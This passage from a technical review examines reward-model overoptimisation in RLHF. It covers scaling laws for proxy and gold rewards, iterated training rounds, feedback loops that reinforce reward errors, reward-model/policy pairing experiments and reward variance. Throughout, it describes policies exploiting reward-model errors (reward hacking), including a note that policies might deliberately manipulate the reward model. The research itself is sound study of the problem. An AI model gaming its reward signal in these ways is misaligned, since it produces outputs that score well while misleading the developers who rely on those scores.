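With a perfect proxy, the two curves would coincide. Overoptimisation begins where the gold curve turns down while the proxy curve is still rising.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the InstructGPT setting. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for validation. They also shifted all scores so that the SFT model's average was zero. A negative average gold score therefore indicates a policy worse than the one training started from.

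They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the SFT model generates $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ changes no weights, but always giving the winning answer amounts to a new policy, whose divergence from the SFT model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

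One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one that a weak proxy with 12 million parameters rated highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-rated of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-rated of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, since it scored this answer above the sponge, which is correct. Scores on a single question are much more erratic than averages over many.

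### The shape of the gold curve

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the average gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and $R$ the gain in gold score over the SFT model. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted to the data separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gold score gained per unit of distance before deductions, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the deductions grow.

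The formulas imply that the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond the point of zero gain, the reward model's errors have left the policy worse than it was before the stage began.

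Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way. That formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very early in training.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, so optimising the proxy never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline, and so the coefficient $\beta$, to the distribution shift described in earlier sections, in which the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained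 on. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their observation in other experiments that optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore delayed the decline but did not make the early gains steeper.

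More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Repeating the data did not improve the gold score.

The result most relevant to compounding is Gao and colleagues' comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The pattern was similar with proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. If a weaker starting policy made reward errors more damaging, the gap should have been wider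 for the smaller policy. The effects of a weak policy and a weak reward model therefore look closer to additive than compounding here. The evidence is limited, because the comparison covered two policy sizes and a small SFT model is not the same as one with a particular fault, such as a habit of producing answers that fool the reward model.

### The KL penalty

In runs where the policy and proxy both had 1.2 billion parameters, adding a KL penalty, whatever its strength, did not noticeably change the gold score a policy had at a given distance. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, as stopping training early would have. It also widened the gap between the two scores at a given distance, because it raised the proxy score but not the gold score.

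This result is compatible with the worked example in the previous section, where halving the penalty cut the true reward by almost half. The weaker penalty lowered the reward there by letting the policy move further, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance. A developer who can tell when to stop may therefore not need the penalty, but telling when to stop usually requires knowing the true reward. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO already limits how much the policy changes at each step, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

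KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one that combines the number of comparisons $M$ with the KL budget $K$, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point:

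$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\lesssim\; s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The proof treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws is typically about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A policy allowed a KL divergence of $K$ nats can do roughly as well as one that picks the best of $e^K$ answers, which gives a limit of $s\sqrt{2K}$. This explains the square root of the KL divergence in the earlier formulas. The comparisons set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, only a share $p$ of these are relevant to the prompt, and the data carry no information about any others. The policy therefore chooses among at most about $2pM$ answers, however large $K$ is.

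The smaller limit applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula also implies that preference data have steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 600 comparisons would take $600^4$ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

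This theory explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, which is the best possible estimate. A policy's expected score under that proxy equals its expected true reward, so overoptimisation can't happen. Real proxies are less accurate, and their additional error causes the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

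Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score over best-of-$N$ sampling, with $N$ up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The clean-label results for the two larger proxies gave statistically significant support for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over all three alternatives.

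Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, choosing each winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve still explained at least about 95% of the variation, although plain $\log M$ now fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Noise of this kind averages out as comparisons accumulate, but a mistake that most raters share would not.

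The experiments did not train a policy. The second optimisation method reweighted 8,192 stored answers using the exact solution of the penalised objective. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8 nats from the initial policy, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Larger datasets also contained more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

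### What repeated rounds should do in theory

In iterated RLHF, each new reward model trains on the kinds of answers that the last one misjudged. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the distances add up, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round. Each round then contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

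$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The improvement over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. At the distance where a single round's gold score would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that score. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, and expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

Their calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, so that the distances can be summed. It also assumes that every round starts from as good a position as the first, with no lasting damage to the policy. Later simulations suggest that the second assumption can be badly wrong.

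### Four rounds in simulation

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

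Repeating the rounds helped considerably. After one round, policies more than about 200 nats from the SFT model had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after the third. Every configuration still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

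The first-round proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons, so it may have been unusually weak, which would make the later improvement look larger. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used a different setting, even 2,000 comparisons were barely enough to beat chance.

Average scores can also hide differences between proxy and gold scores on the highest-scoring answers, which affect the policy's training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions grew further apart at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. Retraining shifted the range of answers on which the reward model was accurate to follow the policy, but the model still became unreliable beyond that range.

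Wolf and colleagues then varied three choices.

The reward model could train on only the newest comparisons, on an equal number from each round that added up to one round's worth, or on all the comparisons so far. Using all of them was clearly best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This advantage may come mainly from dataset size, since by the fourth round the full dataset was four times as large as the other two. Mixing old and new comparisons without increasing the total was only slightly better than using the newest. Training on all the comparisons also takes longer with every round.

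**How to combine reward models.** The policy could train against the newest proxy, the average score of all proxies so far, the lowest of those scores, or a single proxy made by averaging the proxies' weights. With 70-million-parameter proxies, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, using the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from pooled data.

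The policy could start each round from the SFT model, from the previous round's policy, or from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights. Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies started from an in-between point improved each round on average, but they did not catch up with those restarted from the SFT model, and runs that had overoptimised severely did not recover.

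The clearest comparison is between continued and restarted policies whose reward models both learned from a sample of every round. The restarted policies improved each round, while the continued ones got worse. The policies differed mainly in their starting point, but their comparison data also differed because each policy generated the answers for its own next set.

### Why restarting stops errors from accumulating

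Restarting the policy each round removes the faults it learned but keeps the comparisons that exposed them. If the first policy learned to produce a kind of bad answer that the proxy overrates, the second proxy trains on examples of that answer with correct labels. A policy that continues from its current weights keeps the fault, and the next round of training has to undo it.

The exact solution lets us quantify this by adding a second round to the previous section's invented example, in which the reward model overrated exploits. The second round uses the same penalty of 0.5, measured from the policy that round starts with.

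| Reward model in round two | Restart from the SFT model | Continue from round one |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 0.769 | 0.859 |
| Error still present | 0.680 | 0.369 |

Continuing is much worse than restarting if the error remains, because the policy is rewarded for the same exploit in both rounds. But if retraining has corrected the error, continuing is better. Exploits fall from 12% of answers to 2.5%, and the good answers benefit from two rounds of optimisation instead of one.

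Wolf and colleagues' continued policies did not get the extra gain. One reason they give is a loss of entropy. After long optimisation, a policy's answers vary very little, so a good answer that has become extremely rare may never come back. The exact solution does not account for this. Comparisons between such similar answers may also be uninformative, which would make the next reward model worse too.

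Restarting has other drawbacks. Each round discards the previous round's policy training, so no policy can get further than a single run takes it. Faults in the SFT model also return in full at the start of every round.

### When retraining reinforces the errors

New comparisons don't always correct the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a feedback loop in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors, its answers become the next training data, and retraining on them reinforces those same errors. Ordinary iterated training ignores the effect of today's answers on tomorrow's reward model. Their remedy adds that effect to the score. In its simplest form the added term is

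$$-\,(r - r^*)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $r^*$ the true reward, and $\nabla_\phi r$ the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights $\phi$. An overrated answer loses score, and it loses more if training on it would change its own score a lot.

In their main demonstration, which used no language model, the "answer" was a point in a ten-dimensional space with a single small region of high true reward, and the reward model was a small neural network. Standard iterated training first moved towards that region and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model helped standard training considerably. This supports the previous section's argument about misspecification.

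The demonstration also combined two choices that did poorly in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. It continued the policy from one iteration to the next, and it trained the reward model on only the latest 50 samples, five of them new at each iteration. The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. Neither gives much reason to expect collapse when a developer pools comparisons across iterations, uses a large enough reward model and restarts the policy each time.

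Gauthier and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another model of the same size to provide the preferences. A third model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. It judged the corrected version better than standard training 440 times and worse 256 times, with 121 ties. That version used the simulated true preferences when choosing answers, which a real developer could not do. A practical version, which estimated the reward error from the change between successive reward models, had a smaller lead, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The results show that the correction helped, but they do not show that standard training had collapsed.

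Even pooling and restarting may work slowly. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes five rounds of this kind, tracking an unwanted bias that reinforcement learning had amplified. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. The bias grew about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed only in the fifth, once the preference data contained less of it. By then the policy's overall quality was also improving less. A team that stopped after three rounds, when Wolf and colleagues' gains flattened, would have stopped before the bias began to slow.

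### Larger simulations in 2026

Recent simulations use larger models, but mostly for a single round. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its reward models were language models that compare two stories and state which is better. The proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the gold judge had 32 billion. Training used online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of answers from the current policy. This was not iterated RLHF, despite the fresh answers, because the proxy stayed fixed throughout.

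Raychev and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their policies' Elo scores, which are calculated from wins in head-to-head comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a trained proxy of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of that proxy, the policy peaked lower but ended higher, at 542. Training the proxy improved the best policy reached during the run but not the final one, so much of its benefit depended on stopping early.

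Proxies that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, proxies that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating. The two kinds of proxy were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge answered directly and had the same kind of training as the direct proxies, so those proxies may have resembled it more closely in ways that mattered for the policy. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

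A general weakness of these simulations is that the gold model comes from the same family as the proxies. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout, and Raychev and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 models. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident-sounding answers, a policy can exploit this while both scores rise. The gap between the scores reflects only the errors that the two models don't share, so a simulation can underestimate the damage that human raters would notice. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with the ordering from Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence of how accurate it is on stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps.

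A gold model is also far more consistent than a group of people. In most of these experiments it gives the same answer every time and applies one standard to every prompt, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with one another. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels simulate random disagreement, but not raters who change their standards between rounds or are misled by a persuasive policy.

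This design limits the size of the reward models it can test, because the gold model has to be better than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model for policies and proxies of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for those of about 3 billion. For the strongest reward models in use, no better model is available to serve as the gold model, so applying the same curves to them is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their formulas might fail for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

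## Experiments that pair different reward models with different policies

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts whose answers people or automatic checks have already ranked. This test doesn't involve the policy being trained, but during training the reward model scores only that policy's answers. A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the reward model will train the developer's own policy.

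### What pairing can show

Suppose a developer has two policies and two reward models, runs reinforcement learning on all four pairs, and rates each result out of 10. The numbers are invented.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 4 |

Reward model B is a point better for policy 1 and a point worse for policy 2, so neither reward model is simply the better one. If policy 2 had reached 6 with B, then B would have been a point better in both rows, and each result would be the sum of a policy's quality and a reward model's quality. With $Y$ for the rating, the effect of fit is

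$$(Y_{1B} - Y_{1A}) - (Y_{2B} - Y_{2A}) = 1 - (-1) = 2,$$

and it is zero when quality alone explains the results. The four-run test for compounding is the special case in which one policy and one reward model are faulty.

An experiment with many reward models and a single policy fills only one row of this table. It can show that benchmark scores fail to predict results, but it can't distinguish a reward model that fits that policy poorly from one that would train any policy badly.

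### Ten reward models and ten policies

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested all 100 combinations of ten policies and ten reward models. All the models were based on Meta's LLaMA2-7B, and the data came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They varied model quality by changing the amount of training data, using up to 10,000 example answers for the policies and up to 100,000 comparisons for the reward models. They then trained each policy with each reward model for 200 steps of PPO, and GPT-4 rated the resulting policy's answers from 1 to 10.

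Better policies and better reward models generally gave better results, but past a certain quality, improving either one no longer helped. This plateau could arise because each has diminishing returns on its own, so it doesn't by itself show that the policies and reward models were poorly matched. Training may also have been too short (200 steps of 32 answers) for the advantage of the best reward models to appear.

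Before looking for the cause in the reward scores, Lu and colleagues checked that the change of prompts between stages was not responsible. The policies answered the reinforcement learning prompts about as well as the SFT prompts, and the reward models could still distinguish reference answers from worse ones. They then took answers to 1,000 prompts from the policies ranked first and fifth, and asked people with expertise in computer science to choose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy wrote it. The best reward model disagreed with these judges on 35% of pairs according to the abstract, but on about 40% according to the body of the paper. An appendix supports the higher figure, with a match rate of 60.5%.

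The reward model disagreed on 40% of the policies' pairs, where random guessing would disagree on 50%. The same appendix seems to put its accuracy on ordinary test pairs at only 66.1%. (The table lists that number under the policy and 5.24 under the reward model, but the headings are probably swapped, since the policies were rated out of 10.) If so, the reward model was already wrong on 34% of ordinary pairs, and the change of answers accounts for only about six points of the 40%. Using a 70-billion-parameter base model did not remove the gap. Accuracy on test pairs rose to 67.6%, while agreement on the policies' answers stayed at 60.4%.

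### The SEAM score

When Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and the human judges disagreed, training gave significantly better results. They designed a score called SEAM to find such prompts without human judges. For a prompt $x$ with a known good answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of worse answers,

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\max\{r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}),\,0\}.$$

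A prompt's risk depends on how likely the policy is to give the worse answer and how much the reward model overrates that answer relative to the better one. The prompt is risky only if the reward model overrates a worse answer that the policy is likely to give.

The worse answers, 30 for each prompt, came from one of three sources: GPT-4, which wrote deliberately poor answers; good answers to similar but different questions; or an attack program that altered text until it fooled the reward model. Removing the riskiest fifth of the prompts improved results by 4.5%, while removing a random fifth made no significant difference. The GPT-4 version worked best and also reduced the levelling-off. The attack version worked worst. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its garbled answers, which the policy would almost never produce.

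Taken literally, the way they computed the score reverses the role of likelihood. Long answers have minute probabilities, so they replaced the probability with its logarithm divided by the answer's length. This number is negative, so low scores now count as risky. If the reward model overrates two answers by 2 points each, and their length-normalised log-probabilities are −1.8 and −9.3, they contribute −3.6 and −18.6, so the answer that the policy is far less likely to give makes the prompt look riskier. The benefit of filtering may therefore come mostly from the size of the reward model's mistakes.

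SEAM also flagged many of the same prompts for different pairs. The riskiest fifth of prompts for the best policy and reward model overlapped by 64% with the riskiest fifth for the pair ranked fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. SEAM therefore seems to detect prompts that are hard for any reward model of this kind more than it detects mismatches between two particular models.

The grid also confounds the reward models' data with their starting weights, because those trained on more comparisons started from better SFT models. In addition, the reward model and policy share an SFT model in only some of the pairs.

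### High benchmark scores and poor training results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark for reward models and tests whether scores on it predict the results of training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

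One experiment used PPO to train a single policy against 17 different reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO. The reward models were also used for best-of-16 sampling from the same policy, on a partly different set of tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
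|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, same prompts as PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, same prompts, preferences deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, other prompts only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models spanned almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO spanned 1.2 points and ranked in a different order. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring one produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark did identify the reward models with flipped preferences, so it can rule out very bad ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 developers also remarked that such benchmarks do not predict training results.

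The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but nearly the worst training results. The policies trained against them averaged 55.6, which was 4.5 points below the matched group's 60.1. Since the policy started at 54.1, they gained only a quarter as much as the matched group. Training the reward model on other prompts lowered the average by less, about 2.3 points.

The cleanest comparison is between reward models that had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes over the data, and differed only in the model they started from. The one that started from Tulu led to a score of 60.4, while the two that started from Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both built from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they differ only in their later training. Malik and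 colleagues used only reward models with the same tokeniser as the policy, so they did not test less closely related models.

These results all come from one policy, so they don't show whether the Llama-based reward models fit that policy poorly or are worse for training policies in general, despite their scores. Training a Llama Instruct policy with the same reward models would distinguish the two explanations, because it would work well only if the problem was poor fit.

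### Equal accuracy and unequal regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed the difference in ancestry. They made ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and used the same model as the starting policy. Each reward model in turn served as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the share of the possible gain that training on the proxy achieved:

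$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were trained with the same settings, one on the proxy and one on the gold model. A share of 1 means nothing was lost, and a low share means high regret.

More accurate proxies generally achieved a larger share. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for only about 40% of the variation under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different regret. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxies could not produce such differences, so some of the errors must have been systematic. Accuracy does not measure how easily a policy can exploit systematic errors.

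Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers made it a slightly better predictor of PPO results, raising the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, but a worse predictor of best-of-$n$ results, where the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. For PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a mid-ranked one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards top-ranked answers and the reward model then has to rank those. Rewriting the test prompts also weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results, which fits the 2.3-point drop that Malik and colleagues found with other prompts.

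The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent. Several of the gold models were also trained on data with some labels flipped, which makes them unusual proxies for human preferences.

### Reward variance

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two answers it scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt.

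Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a prompt, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$. If their scores differ by $\Delta$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. One reward model scores the answers 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. With $p = 0.5$, the variance is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The gradient that favours the good answer is proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$, so without a KL penalty the policy takes 40 times as long to improve by the same amount with the second reward model.

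The policy matters just as much. If it gives the good answer only once in 1,000 tries, the variance under the reward model with the wide gap falls from 0.16 to about 0.0006, and the gradient is initially 250 times smaller. One policy can therefore improve quickly while another improves very slowly on the same scores.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that, for simplified policies with a separate adjustable weight for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

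GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which would cancel the effect of the narrow gap in the two-answer example but would not help a policy that almost never samples the good answer. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, though their main experiments used RLOO, a related algorithm without this rescaling.

The policy in those experiments had 2.8 billion parameters, and another reward model supplied the true reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth proxy was the true reward with its scores squeezed together, which left its accuracy perfect but reduced its variance to 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Training on this sixth proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, even training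 on the true reward itself was slower than training on a proxy.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and much of the contrast is due to the artificially squeezed one. Among the five ordinary proxies, higher variance always went with higher accuracy on the policy's answers, so only the squeezed model separates the two. The correlations also reflect the speed of early improvement. With longer training, the proxies' gains in true reward stopped earlier and could reverse.

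Razin and colleagues then paired four public reward models with several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. This is more direct evidence that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy than a test with only one policy or one reward model could give. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it. Because the four reward models differed in several ways at once, the experiment can't show which difference made one suit a particular policy.

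### Errors that matter to one policy and not another

Some of the same researchers have since studied which reward model errors affect a given policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple model in which the push that training gives an answer equals the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

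Suppose a policy gives a bad answer half the time, a passable one 49% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.255. Training pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.49 × 0.245, or 0.12, for the passable answer and 0.01 × 0.745, or 0.007, for the excellent one. Training on the true reward therefore moves the policy mainly towards the passable answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the passable answer 0, only the excellent answer becomes more likely. The error makes the reward model less accurate but more effective for training this policy. It would help much less if the policy already gave the excellent answer often.

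Shang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed amount of training, errors on very improbable answers have almost no effect. The probability below which an answer's errors are negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This is consistent with the earlier example in which rare worthless answers took over the policy, because that example assumed training all the way to the exact optimum.

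These results led to versions of accuracy that give more weight to the mistakes that most harm a given policy. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Different answers, shared ancestry or too little spread

There are three main explanations for why a reward model that tests well can train a policy badly. The policy's answers may differ from those the reward model learned to judge, the reward model may descend from a different model than the policy does, or its scores may barely separate the policy's answers.

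The *RewardBench 2* results do not fit the simplest version of the first explanation. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 answers from the same policy they then failed to train, so they could judge its initial answers well. They could still have misjudged its later answers, once PPO had moved the policy to answers that 16 samples would rarely include. Wen and colleagues' finding about top-ranked answers gives this some support, as does Razin and colleagues' observation that reward models trained a policy poorly, and tended to cause overoptimisation, when their accuracy was high on other models' answers but low on the policy's own.

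Shared ancestry has the most direct support, because one comparison changed only the starting model. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own starting model slightly higher than other reward models do. A Tulu-based reward model might therefore discourage a Tulu policy from leaving its usual style, much as a KL penalty would, but this is speculation. Shared ancestry is not sufficient, because regret varied among Wen and colleagues' models even though they all had it. It may not always be necessary either, since Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward model worked about equally well from either of two starting points.

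Too little spread in the scores would explain why the same reward models did best at best-of-16 but badly in PPO. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses their size. Training curves could help test this, because the reward model's score should rise slowly if the spread is too small.

*R-Align* (2026) has such curves for a different pair of reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that write out a judgement. The two had similar benchmark scores, and each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. On a mix of general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, the policy kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B. Too little spread in the rewards can't be the cause, because the reward rose steadily in both runs. Shared ancestry could be, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, but the two reward models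 also differ in size and training.

A reward model's size alone can change the outcome of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train one 7-billion-parameter policy, and the largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while with the largest its answers stayed about the same length. The difference seems to come from the quality of the reward models themselves, but testing a single policy isn't enough to be sure.

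None of these experiments separates all three explanations. An experiment that could do so would train both a Tulu policy and a Llama Instruct policy against reward models derived from each, using the same prompts and rescaling the scores so that every pair started with the same reward variance. If the related pairs still did better, reward variance could not be the reason. Comparing the reward models with human judges throughout training would then show whether the unrelated ones became inaccurate only after the policy's answers had changed.

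## Experiments that change the supervised stage and then run reinforcement learning

The pairing experiments mainly varied the reward model. Other researchers have instead damaged or varied the SFT stage, then run the same reinforcement learning and compared the final models.

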